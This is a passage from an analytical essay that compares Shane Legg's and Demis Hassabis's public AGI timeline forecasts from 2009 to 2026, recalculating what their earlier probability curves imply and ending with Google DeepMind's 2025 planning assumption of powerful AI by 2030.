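The prediction did not come true by its deadline. By the end of 2019 researchers had a learned version of every ability on Legg's list, but nobody had combined them into the single system he had predicted. A laboratory might have built one by then if it had tried, but Legg had said he expected to see such a system, not just that one would be possible. He had also co-founded DeepMind, which could have tried to build one, and this should have made the prediction easier to fulfil.

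Gato came nearly two and a half years after the deadline and still lacked sound. Whether it was "impressive" is debatable, because specialized programs did better at many of its tasks. This and the supercomputer forecast suggest that Legg saw roughly what was coming but expected it about two years too soon. A two-year error would hardly matter for his forecast of human-level AI, which spanned a wide range of dates. It would matter more if errors grew with the length and difficulty of the forecast, because human-level AI was both further away and much harder than Gato.

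### Does computing power bring the algorithms?

The usual objection to forecasts like Legg's is that faster hardware doesn't by itself produce the necessary software. Wood argued similarly on his blog in early 2010 that Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the raw power of hardware. He said a forecaster also needs an estimate of progress in software, and he knew of none.

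A hardware trend can show at most when computers will be fast enough for AGI. Somebody also has to find the right algorithm, so the trend gives only the earliest possible date. Even to estimate that date, a forecaster has to know how much computing power AGI needs, which depends on the algorithm. An inefficient algorithm might need a thousand times as much as an efficient one.

In his 2009 post, Legg didn't say how much computing power AGI would need. He wrote that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. If computers were already fast enough, his graph of their future speed gave him no basis for expecting AGI in 2025 or 2028.

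He answered this in the same passage, writing that more computing power gives researchers "a more powerful tool with which to hunt" for algorithms and lets the algorithms they find be less efficient. With a hundred times the computing power, for example, a researcher can test a hundred times as many small designs, or use a design that wastes 99 percent of its calculations. He also argued that incentives will lead more people to search for algorithms. He therefore claimed that computing power makes the discovery of good algorithms much more likely, not that it was sufficient.

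Progress since 2009 supports this claim. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, which its creators trained on two graphics cards, recognized objects in photographs much better than earlier programs had. The amount of computing needed to match its performance has since fallen about threefold a year, twice as fast as Moore's law, according to Genewein and colleagues. They attribute such gains largely to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, as one would expect if a growing number of people were searching with ever better tools. By 2026 the search had produced OpenAI systems that proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, which the report gives as an example of what today's most expensive AI runs can do.

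But Legg and his co-authors also accept much of the objection. They write that brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, even in chess, and that the big advances come from searching more cleverly. They describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the current way of building models won't reach human-level AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. More computing power should help people find those additions sooner, but there is no curve that predicts the year.

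Legg's 2023 account comes closest to connecting the trend with a date, because it includes a threshold, which is training on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Models passed it in the decade he expected, and big things did start to happen. He gave Patel no separate reason why AGI should follow about five years later rather than twenty-five. That part of the forecast depends on his judgment of how hard the remaining problems are, and in 2023 he thought a number of years of research would probably solve them.

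## Legg's forecast repeated and then raised, 2018 to 2026

The first date in Legg's forecast passed at the end of 2018 without human-level AI. In 2009 he had made 2018 the lower end of his 90 percent range, and in 2011 he had told Kruel that human-level AI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by then. Its absence gave him little reason to worry, because the curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028 gives only about a 2 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2018. But the same curve gives a 17 percent chance before the end of 2022 and a 36 percent chance before mid-December 2025, so it became harder to defend with each year that AGI failed to appear.

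### What Legg said from 2022 to 2025

Legg made his most cautious statement of this period on DeepMind's podcast in February 2022. He told the host, Hannah Fry, that he had always felt that "somewhere around 2030-ish it was about a 50-50 chance", and that this still seemed reasonable (*DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, 2022). He said there was maybe some chance of AGI within a decade if the next ten years brought as much progress as the last ten, but that otherwise it might take three decades or so.

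Legg was probably speaking loosely, although taken literally this is two years later than 2028. He said he had always felt this way, and "some chance" by 2032 is an odd description of something with even odds by 2030. His remark about three decades is more informative. It fits the long tail he had described to Kruel much better than it fits the curve on his blog.

In September 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, TIME reported that Legg had not changed his forecast of 2028. He also told the magazine there was a 70 percent chance that he and others would have worked out by then how to make powerful AI systems behave as their creators intend. Combined with his 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, this implies a 15 percent chance of AGI arriving by then without such a solution, if the two events are independent. If they are not, the chance could be as high as 30 percent.

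He gave his clearest statement to Patel in October 2023: "I think there's a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028." He joked that somebody would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, which shows that his forecast included all of 2028. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI took longer, because researchers often hit unexpected problems. When Patel asked what would most likely cause a delay, Legg said he didn't know.

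The only figure for the later years is second-hand. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that Legg said in 2023 that there was an 80 percent chance within 13 years, before 2037. If this is accurate, he was giving less weight to late dates than in his 2011 interview. Assuming only that AGI had not arrived by October 2023, the blog curve gives an 85 percent chance by the end of 2036, while the wider curve that fits his answers to Kruel gives about 60 percent.

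Press coverage has made Legg seem to repeat his forecast more often than he did. In January 2024, *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024) reported that Legg "estimates" a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, but it linked to the TIME profile from four months earlier. Mordi, a writer for the website AIgazine, did describe a separate exchange. Legg was hiring a senior economist to study the economy after AGI, which he called "on the horizon". When someone asked what that meant, he gave a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Mordi complained that nobody in the exchange had defined "minimal AGI".

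Legg defined minimal AGI at length when he returned to the podcast in December 2025 for Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Fry told him that he had been "incredibly consistent" for over a decade and asked whether he still put the odds at 50-50 by 2028. He said yes, for minimal AGI, and pointed her to his blog from 2009. He said full AGI would come "three, four, five, six years later", which is 2031 to 2034 counting from 2028, and agreed when Fry asked whether it would be within a decade.

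Earlier in the conversation he had said that minimal AGI could take one year or five, and guessed "probably about two or so". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported both versions of the forecast, but they don't quite match. Two years from that podcast is December 2027, a year before the deadline he had described to Patel. "About two" may have been his most likely date and the end of 2028 his median, which would be later if his probabilities were skewed toward later dates, or he may not have been thinking that precisely.

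Legg's account of the remaining work hardly changed between 2023 and December 2025. In 2023 he told Patel that the remaining problems looked solvable with "a number of years of research". In December 2025 he told Fry that models were still poor at learning new skills over time and at reasoning about what they saw, and that he expected researchers to fix these weaknesses "over a number of years". By then 2028 was more than two years closer, so unless he now meant fewer years, this reasoning supported that date less well than before.

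### The change in November 2026

In September 2026, Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had arrived, but he was already sounding more confident about the near future. In the DeepMind Institute's launch essay, he, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that AI systems still failed at some basic tasks, but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Such failures are what keep a system below even minimal AGI, so Legg was in effect predicting minimal AGI soon, though he didn't say how soon.

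In posts on X on 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI "before 2028" at over 50 percent, and then at 65 percent. It was his first upward revision since he began forecasting in 1999.

The increase is larger than it looks because Legg also made the deadline a year earlier. "Before 2028" ends on 31 December 2027, whereas "by 2028", as he had explained it to Patel, includes all of 2028. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 could easily give only 35 or 40 percent before 2028.

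Suppose that in December 2025 Legg thought minimal AGI was equally likely to arrive in any given month, as long as it hadn't arrived already. A 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 then works out to about 1.9 percent a month. By 25 November 2026 AGI had not arrived, and about 13 months remained before 2028. At that rate, the chance of AGI in those 13 months is 22 percent. Legg answered 65 percent, but he should have answered 22 percent if he had learned nothing in 2026 except that AGI had not yet arrived.

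If Legg had meant the start of 2028 all along, his earlier forecast would have implied a higher monthly chance, and he should have answered about 31 percent. On either reading, he at least doubled his estimate. A 65 percent chance in 13 months requires a chance of nearly 8 percent a month. If that rate continued through 2028, the chance of minimal AGI by the end of that year would be about 87 percent.

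### What the original curve implies

The same reasoning applies to the years when Legg's forecast didn't change. If he learned only that AGI had not arrived, his probability of AGI by 2028 would fall, because the probability he had given to past years would be divided among all the remaining years, including those after 2028, in proportion to what each already had.

The calculation assumes that Legg's forecast follows the log-normal curve worked out above from his mode and mean, which starts at the end of 2009 and has a median wait of 17.9 years and a spread of 0.338. It also assumes that each year he gives means the end of that year, that what he called "roughly human level" in 2009 is the same as minimal AGI, and that the only new information is that minimal AGI has not arrived.

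Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that the original curve gave to AGI arriving by date *t*. If AGI has not arrived by today, the chance that it arrives by a later date is

(*F*(later date) − *F*(today)) / (1 − *F*(today))

If 1,000 possible histories had AGI arrival dates distributed according to Legg's curve, AGI would have arrived in 364 of them by the podcast of 11 December 2025. It had not arrived by then in the real world, so only the other 636 remain possible. AGI arrives before the start of 2028 in 140 of those (22 percent) and by the end of 2028 in 204 (32 percent), whereas Legg said 50 percent.

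By 25 November 2026, AGI has arrived in 430 of the histories. It arrives before 2028 in 74 of the remaining 570, or 13 percent, whereas Legg said 65 percent.

| Date | Legg's forecast | Original curve: chance before 2028 | Original curve: chance by the end of 2028 | Original curve: even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | mode 2025, mean 2028 | 50% | 57% | end of 2027 |
| February 2022 | "about a 50-50 chance" around 2030 | 43% | 51% | late 2028 |
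| October 2023 | "a 50% chance" by 2028 | 36% | 45% | late 2029 |
| December 2025 | 50-50 by 2028 for minimal AGI | 22% | 32% | early 2031 |
| November 2026 | 65% before 2028 for minimal AGI | 13% | 24% | late 2031 |

The last column shows how far the date would have moved if Legg had only let time pass. His median would have moved from the end of 2027 to late 2031 without any change in his assumptions. In December 2025 the median from his original curve, adjusted in this way, was about five years away. Legg told Fry that five years was about as long as minimal AGI might take.

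Other readings of his numbers give similar results. If the forecast is counted from 1999 or 2011, or if his years refer to their first day instead of their last, the December 2025 figures range from 18 to 24 percent before 2028 and from 27 to 35 percent by the end of 2028. The November 2026 figure ranges from 11 to 14 percent. The wider curve from the Kruel interview makes the gap bigger because it puts more probability in the 2030s and 2040s. As of December 2025, it gives 19 percent by the end of 2028, and as of November 2026, it gives 7 percent before 2028.

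The table also shows that the gap opened after February 2022. At that time Legg was, if anything, slightly less optimistic than his old curve, since he gave a 50 percent chance by the end of 2030 and the curve gave 63 percent. In October 2023 he was five percentage points above the curve for the end of 2028, and in December 2025 he was eighteen points above it. So he became more optimistic during the years when large language models took off, while he and his interviewers described the forecast as unchanged.

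### Whether progress in AI justifies it

None of this shows that Legg was wrong to keep saying 50 percent, because he also learned other things between 2009 and 2025. The 636 remaining histories include many in which researchers never found a good way to train language models and AGI was still decades off, and others in which machines could already write software and hold a conversation. A well-calibrated forecaster who started with Legg's curve would average 32 percent across all of them, going lower in the discouraging ones and higher in the promising ones. By saying 50 percent, Legg was placing the real world among the more promising histories.

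A probability of 32 percent is odds of 0.47 to 1 (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. To move from 32 to 50 percent, he needed evidence about 2.1 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by the end of 2028 as if it isn't. The same calculation for October 2023 gives a factor of only about 1.2.

Those are modest requirements, and the progress of language models probably met them. Legg told Patel that "something fundamental has changed", because researchers now knew how to build models with some understanding of what was going on, and could improve them by scaling. Such a development is more likely if AGI is a few years off than if it is decades away. His estimate of 50 percent in December 2025 was therefore reasonable, but it was a new and more optimistic judgment that he presented as the old one.

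Legg's 65 percent is harder to justify. Reaching it from the original curve requires evidence about twelve times as likely if minimal AGI is coming before 2028 as if it isn't. Some of that evidence had accumulated by December 2025, when his forecast implied a probability of 22 to 31 percent. But rising from there to 65 percent in less than a year still requires new evidence that favors arrival before 2028 by a factor of between four and seven.

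AI did advance unusually fast in that time. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected less. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. In March 2025, Todd had predicted that the four main sources of progress would keep working through 2028. They had done so up to October 2026, but his numerical forecasts of AI's abilities by the end of 2026 were too low. Computing power was also growing quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

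But fast progress justifies raising a forecast only to the extent that it exceeds what the forecaster already expected. Most of the people Todd scored had expected less progress than occurred, so they had good reason to move their dates earlier. The exceptions were mainly the leaders of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. Things they expected in six months took between six and 18. Legg's expectations were probably closer to theirs than to the superforecasters', because anyone who gives minimal AGI an even chance within about three years must expect a lot of progress in the first year. He therefore had less reason than most to revise his forecast.

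Legg may also have changed what he counts as AGI. If minimal AGI is easier to achieve than what he had in mind in 2009, part of the gap between his forecasts and the original curve comes from the new definition rather than new evidence. That can't explain the jump between December 2025 and November 2026, because he was forecasting minimal AGI both times. The best evidence for that jump would be progress on the weaknesses he had described to Fry, such as learning new skills over time.

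## What Hassabis has said, from "decades" to "two to three years"

Hassabis has rarely named a year for AGI, so readers have to calculate his dates from when he spoke. In 2015 and 2016, his statements implied AGI in the late 2030s or later. By 2023, they implied a date around 2030. The implied date moved to about 2033 during 2025, then to 2029 by October 2026. Yet in April 2026 he said his estimate had not really changed since 2010.

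### "Decades", 2015 to 2018

In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, replied that human-level AI was not just around the corner, and that some people had become too optimistic in predicting it might be. They believed the remaining problems were solvable, but would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power.

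A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which would put human-level AI between 2040 and 2045. The phrase could also mean a large group of people. But the founders evidently had a long wait in mind, because they added that this would probably disappoint the most optimistic observers and would give the field some time to deal with safety and ethics. Legg signed the essay even though he had forecast an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, only thirteen years after the essay.

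On 4 November 2015, Hassabis gave a public lecture at the British Museum for two British engineering and television societies. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) quotes him as saying that human-level general AI was "many decades away", but that the debate about its ethics should start now. When an audience member brought up Stephen Hawking's fear of AI, Hassabis replied that it was easy to get carried away with science-fiction scenarios that were also many decades away.

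He ended a lecture at Oxford on 24 February 2016 with almost the same sentence, but without the "many". In the captions that the University of Oxford (2016) published with the recording, he calls human-level AI "decades away". AlphaGo was due to play Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, two weeks later. Hassabis told the audience that AlphaGo's earlier victory over a professional had come roughly a decade sooner than many experts expected, but he didn't suggest that experts might be making the same mistake about AGI.

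At about this time, Hassabis also said at a news conference about a DeepMind learning algorithm that "any kind of technology that we need to worry about" was "many, many decades away", as reported in TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*. This quotation is even stronger but less useful, because he was forecasting danger, and a person could expect AGI much sooner while thinking it would be safe.

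Suleyman was more exact. *DeepMind CEO* (2016), an Android Authority article that mistook him for the chief executive, reported that he told a London conference in December 2016 that general AI was at least a couple of decades away, which means 2036 or later. This was Suleyman's forecast, not Hassabis's, but it suggests that DeepMind's founders could mean "decades" literally in 2016.

By December 2018 Hassabis was no longer quoted giving a date. "There's still much further to go," he told VentureBeat, as quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*. He said board games are fairly easy for AI because the rules specify how each move changes the position, whereas the real world is much harder to predict.

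### "Maybe within a decade", 2023 to January 2025

At a *Wall Street Journal* festival on 2 May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Hassabis said progress had been "pretty incredible" and might even accelerate. He said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". If "a few" means three, that is 2026 to 2033. The headline of Bove (2023), *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, includes only the near end of the range.

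Hassabis later gave a good reason for becoming more optimistic. At Stanford in 2026, he said that probably the only scientific surprise of the previous fifteen years had been how well transformers handled language (transcript in McDowell, 2026). He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the real world or a simulated one. A discovery like that should move a forecast date earlier, unless something else has gone worse than expected.

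He was more guarded in February 2024, when Patel asked him about timelines and mentioned that Legg's median was 2028. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Demis Hassabis* describes him as dodging the question, although he implied that AGI-like systems were on track for 2030 and said he wouldn't be surprised to see them in the next decade. Saying he wouldn't be surprised commits him to very little, because someone who gives an event a 30 percent chance wouldn't be surprised by it either.

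The same month, he began to connect the date with DeepMind's founding. According to Shortform's summary of his Hard Fork podcast interview, he said that progress was in line with a twenty-year prediction from 2010. He repeated this on Google DeepMind's podcast, apparently in August 2024. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's notes on the episode, records him saying that twenty-year projects usually stay twenty years away, but that this one was on track.

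Hassabis made his most optimistic forecast up to then in January 2025. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked him how long AGI would take, and he said it was "probably a handful of years away". When Kantrowitz suggested a couple of years, Hassabis answered, "I think we're probably three to five years away," that is, between January 2028 and January 2030.

### Five to ten years, March 2025 to February 2026

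Less than two months later, on 17 March, Hassabis told journalists at DeepMind's London office that it would take five to ten years, which meant between March 2030 and March 2035. His January range had ended in January 2030, so, taken literally, the two ranges don't overlap.

His stated reasons changed much less than his dates. In January he said models lacked reasoning, long-term memory and the ability to plan at several levels. In March, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, he said that researchers still had to combine planning with models of the physical world, and that they had recently made good progress on such models. Neither statement suggests a setback between January and March.

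Part of the difference may come from how he phrased the March forecast. Asia Business Daily's *Hussabis, Google DeepMind CEO, "Human-level AI to emerge within 5-10 years* quotes him at more length. He said that many capabilities would come to the forefront over five to ten years and that "we will move toward the stage we call AGI". This describes gradual progress, and AGI might arrive at the end of that period or later, but the headline gave the range as the time when AGI would arrive. Hassabis himself applied the longer range to AGI in June and again in December, however, so reporters did not invent it.

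The January figure may also have been a little low, because Hassabis was correcting an interviewer who had just suggested "a couple years", and people who correct a low number often don't move far enough from it. He probably considered a wide range of dates plausible, from about 2028 to the mid-2030s, and gave different parts of that range on different days.

In June 2025 Hassabis, unusually, attached a probability to his forecast. In Wired's *Demis Hassabis on the future of work in the age of AI*, the interviewer said that DeepMind was fifteen years into a twenty-year mission, and Hassabis replied that it was "pretty much dead on track". When the interviewer concluded that AGI was five years away, Hassabis put the chance of reaching it in the next five to ten years at "maybe 50%".

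This could mean a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives at any time before mid-2035. In that case his median was 2035, about five years later than the 2030 target. Or it could mean a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives between mid-2030 and mid-2035, with the other 50 percent split between earlier and later dates. If he split it evenly, his median was the end of 2032. Both medians are later than 2030, so neither reading fits the claim that the project was "dead on track" for that year.

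He made the date sound closer elsewhere in the interview. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes him as saying that if all went well, AGI should lead to an era of travel to the stars, and that this would "begin to happen in 2030". That was the start of the range to which he had given only a 50 percent chance. Headlines also made the date sound closer. *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) gave only the early end of the March range, and *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) did the same with the June forecast and left out the 50 percent chance.

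At a conference in San Francisco on 4 December 2025, Hassabis again said AGI was "quite close" and "like 5 to 10 years away", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). He repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2026. heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* introduced it as five to ten years "at the earliest", which turns the range into a minimum, although the article itself gives the range without that qualifier. In February, at the India AI Impact Summit, he reportedly shortened it to five to eight years.

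### The forecast comes closer in 2026

His language changed in April. He said on the podcast 20VC, transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, that he had "a probability distribution around the timings" and that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within the next five years, meaning by April 2031. In January, five years had been the shortest wait he mentioned.

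A rough calculation shows how much this differs from his forecast of June 2025. Suppose he meant a 50 percent chance of AGI within ten years, with the same chance every month. The chance of going ten years without AGI is then the square of the chance of going five years without it. The five-year chance is therefore the square root of 0.5, or 71 percent, which leaves a 29 percent chance of AGI within five years. Because the monthly chance is constant, the five-year figure would still have been 29 percent in April 2026.

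He could also have meant a 25 percent chance of AGI before mid-2030, 50 percent between mid-2030 and mid-2035, and 25 percent afterwards. If the chance was spread evenly within each period, and he had learned nothing new except that AGI had not yet arrived, then in April 2026 he should have given it about a 30 percent chance within five years. Few people would call 29 or 30 percent "a very good chance", so he had clearly become more optimistic in those ten months.

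In May, at the end of Google I/O, Google's developer conference, Hassabis said that people would look back and realize they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". He told Axios afterwards that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, but now thought 2029 was possible (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). At Stanford the same week, he said it was only a few years away, in 2030 "plus or minus a year". The automatic transcript prints the year as "20, 30", which could be misread as twenty or thirty years.

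Hassabis explained this change better than any of the earlier ones. He told Axios that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were "really happening now". He said coding agents were already making engineers much more productive, though systems were not yet improving without human help. At Stanford he said that several things he had expected to take a bit longer had already arrived. These are good reasons to shorten a forecast, because they concern progress beyond what he had expected.

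He also admitted to Axios that some of his terms were deliberately "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently. He was talking about phrases like "foothills of the singularity", not the year 2030, but the remark shows that he considers how an audience will react when he talks about AGI.

Hassabis's latest forecast appeared in October, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, puts this at roughly 2028 or 2029.

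The *Journal* compared it with a forecast of three to five years from earlier in 2026. Kanchwala notes that other outlets give longer ranges for Davos and India, and calls the path of Hassabis's forecasts "disputed". His original statements resolve most of the dispute. He gave longer ranges in January and February, then in May said 2030 plus or minus a year, which was about three to five years away. The *Journal*'s comparison is therefore fair for the spring but not for the whole year.

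The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, misreports the Stanford forecast as "three to five years" with a margin of error of no more than one year. It also says the October forecast was based partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, which had raised $2.1 billion in May and planned its first human trials. That progress would be weak evidence, because a company can get much better at designing drugs with specialized AI without bringing a general system any closer.

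### The dates his forecasts imply

The table converts each forecast into calendar dates by counting from the month he gave it. "Decades" is counted as at least 20 years, "many decades" as at least 30, and "a few years" as three.

| When | Where | What he said | Dates implied | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2015 | Lecture, British Museum | "many decades away" | 2045 or later | – |
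| Feb 2016 | Lecture, Oxford | "decades away" | 2036 or later | – |
| May 2023 | *Wall Street Journal* festival | "a few years, maybe within a decade" | May 2026 to May 2033 | Nov 2029 |
| Feb 2024 | Interview with Patel | not surprised if in the next decade | by Feb 2034 | – |
| Jan 2025 | Interview with Kantrowitz | "probably three to five years" | Jan 2028 to Jan 2030 | Jan 2029 |
| Mar 2025 | Briefing, London | five to ten years | Mar 2030 to Mar 2035 | Sept 2032 |
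| June 2025 | Video interview | "maybe 50%" in five to ten years | June 2030 to June 2035 | Dec 2032 |
| Dec 2025 | Conference, San Francisco | "5 to 10 years" | Dec 2030 to Dec 2035 | June 2033 |
| Jan 2026 | Davos | five to ten years | Jan 2031 to Jan 2036 | July 2033 |
| Feb 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | five to eight years (reported) | Feb 2031 to Feb 2034 | Aug 2032 |
| Apr 2026 | 20VC podcast | "a very good chance" within five years | by Apr 2031 | – |
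| May 2026 | Stanford | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | 2030 |
| Oct 2026 | *Wall Street Journal* profile | two to three years | Oct 2028 to Oct 2029 | Apr 2029 |

Hassabis's forecasts in 2015 and 2016 put AGI far in the future, but by 2023 they implied a date of about 2030. In January 2025 the implied date moved to 2029. In March he pushed it back by more than three years, and it then slipped gradually to the middle of 2033. From February 2026 it moved earlier again, and his last forecast implies the spring of 2029.

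The slow climb came entirely from repeating "five to ten years". The middle of that range moved ten months later in the ten months between March 2025 and January 2026. The passing of time justifies some of that movement. On Legg's original curve, the date with an even chance of AGI moved about 16 months later in the 26 months before December 2025, or about six months for every ten. The remaining four months are too small a difference to matter in such a rough forecast.

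But Hassabis also saw new progress in that time. Axios wrote in December 2025 that Google's Gemini had recently made giant leaps that alarmed OpenAI. He still gave the same range as in March, most likely because he had a stock answer and didn't recalculate it each time someone asked. Otherwise, he had either expected this kind of progress or learned little about AGI from it.

Hassabis's forecast shortened too much in 2026 for a stock answer or the passing of time to explain it. If he had kept to the dates he gave at Davos, he would have said in October that AGI was about four to nine years away, but he said two to three. The change between May and October was smaller, with the middle of his range going from about four years away to two and a half. Five months of that difference came from the passing of time, but he also brought the date forward by about a year.

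Hassabis's October forecast gave the shortest wait of any of these statements, but the range he gave Kantrowitz in January 2025 started earlier. That range began in January 2028, nine months before the October range begins, and the midpoints of the two ranges are only three months apart. "Nearer and nearer" accurately describes his forecasts in 2026, but since the start of 2025 he has moved his forecast more than four years later and then back to about where it started.

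### Was it always a twenty-year project?

On 20VC, the host, Harry Stebbings, asked Hassabis whether AGI was closer than he had thought and whether his estimate had changed. "Not really," he said. He said that when DeepMind started in 2010, Legg used to write blog posts predicting the date of AGI, which were "still there on the internet for people to check". The founders had extrapolated progress in computing and algorithms and predicted that "it would take around 20 years from when we started out". He thought they were "pretty much on track".

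The posts do exist, but they don't contain a twenty-year forecast. Legg's most likely year was 2025 and his mean was 2028, 15 and 18 years after 2010. The curve derived above from those two numbers gives about a 67 percent chance of human-level AI by November 2030, the company's twentieth anniversary. So 2030 was a cautious version of Legg's forecast, though "around 20 years" is a fair rounding of 18. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* simplified this further by attributing the twenty years to Legg alone.

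The posts are also poor evidence of what Hassabis himself thought. By his own account, his early view was much less settled than a firm date of 2030. At Stanford he recalled that DeepMind's first game-playing system had to learn *Pong* from about 20,000 pixels, and that for months it couldn't win a point. With the company's money running out, he wondered whether they were ten or even twenty years too early. Then the system won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

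In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), Hassabis said, "Obviously I didn't know it could be done in my lifetime." He had just said that he had been thinking about AI for decades, so he may have meant his youth rather than 2010, when he was 34. If he meant 2010, he couldn't have been confident then of finishing in twenty years.

At Stanford, Hassabis said that he would have preferred to build AGI slowly, in an international research centre like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and that it might then have arrived ten years later. If commercial competition has brought AGI forward by ten years and the date is still 2030, then either the founders allowed for the competition in 2010 or something else took ten years longer than they expected. On 20VC he said that AI was ahead of his expectations in most areas, but that a few big things, such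 as learning after training, were still missing. Those gaps could explain why the date hasn't changed, but he didn't make that argument.

From 2023 onwards, the claim is fairly accurate if "around 20 years" allows a year or two either way. Most of his ranges include November 2030 or miss it by no more than a few months. The exceptions are the ranges he gave in January 2025 and October 2026, which end about a year too early. But such a loose standard hides large shifts in his forecasts, since ranges centered on 2029 and 2033 can both meet it.

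The lectures of 2015 and 2016 are the hardest to reconcile with a forecast of 2030, which was only fourteen years away in February 2016. "Decades" can fit 2030 if Hassabis loosely meant more than ten years. He said it in passing, to introduce a remark about ethics, and nobody had asked him for a date. His bar for AGI is also higher than Legg's. In December 2025 Legg put full AGI, which is closer to what Hassabis means, between 2031 and 2034. That is 15 to 18 years after the Oxford lecture, and a speaker might well round 18 years up to "decades".

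Taken literally, "decades" doesn't fit Legg's forecasts. Two decades from February 2016 is 2036, which is also the earliest date that Suleyman's "at least a couple of decades" allows. If Hassabis had shared Legg's original curve, he would have put the chance that human-level AI was at least twenty years away at about 13 percent. The wider curve that fits Legg's answers to Kruel gives about 31 percent. Rounding can't explain what Hassabis said at the British Museum three months earlier, because the chance of a wait of at least thirty years was 2 percent on the first curve and 15 percent on the second.

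The literal reading is therefore more convincing for 2015, when Hassabis said "many decades" and the founders wrote of a generation. The Oxford lecture fits either reading. His public estimate has changed a great deal since 2015, but he may have privately held to 2030 throughout. Legg put his name to "a generation of talented researchers" without giving up his 2028 forecast, and Hassabis was speaking to audiences who had heard Hawking warn that AI could end the human race. If Hassabis did hold to 2030, he was reassuring those audiences with a timescale he thought unlikely.

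## Google DeepMind's planning assumption for 2030

On 2 April 2025, sixteen days after Hassabis told journalists that AGI was five to ten years away, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long plan for preventing AGI from doing severe harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were "highly uncertain about the timelines until powerful AI systems are developed", but found it "plausible that they will be developed by 2030". Legg was among the paper's thirty authors, but Hassabis was not.

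The plan defined powerful AI as "Exceptional AGI", a level on a scale that DeepMind researchers had published in 2023. A system at this level at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. That is far above Legg's minimal AGI, which only has to match a typical person, and probably somewhat below his full AGI. The company's blog post about the plan, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, used a lower bar and a vaguer date. It described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and said it "could be here within the coming years".

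The date in the paper is also slightly imprecise. The paper defines "short timelines" as Exceptional AGI before the end of the current decade, which most people would take to mean the end of 2029, but "by 2030" could include all of 2030.

### Plausible or probable

The paper calls Exceptional AGI by 2030 plausible but gives no probability. People who put the chance anywhere from 10 to 60 percent could accept that wording, which probably made it easier for thirty people to agree on it. Legg could sign it without changing his forecast. Later that year he put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, so he may well have thought Exceptional AGI by 2030 less likely than not.

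A safety team has good reason to prepare for events it considers unlikely. The authors mention the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis because they couldn't wait and see. If being caught unprepared for a disaster is 100 times as bad as the burden of preparing, then preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the disaster is above 1 percent, assuming the preparations work. The plan could therefore make sense even if every author expected AGI in the 2040s. Axios' headline, *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), correctly emphasizes preparation and gives no year for AGI's arrival.

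The evidence in the paper also falls well short of showing that 2030 is likely. The paper lists other people's forecasts to argue that a broad range of dates is reasonable. Several come from the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who estimated when computing would become cheap enough to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Davidson made a separate estimate based on general reasoning about comparable cases, ignoring how AI works. Another figure comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events.

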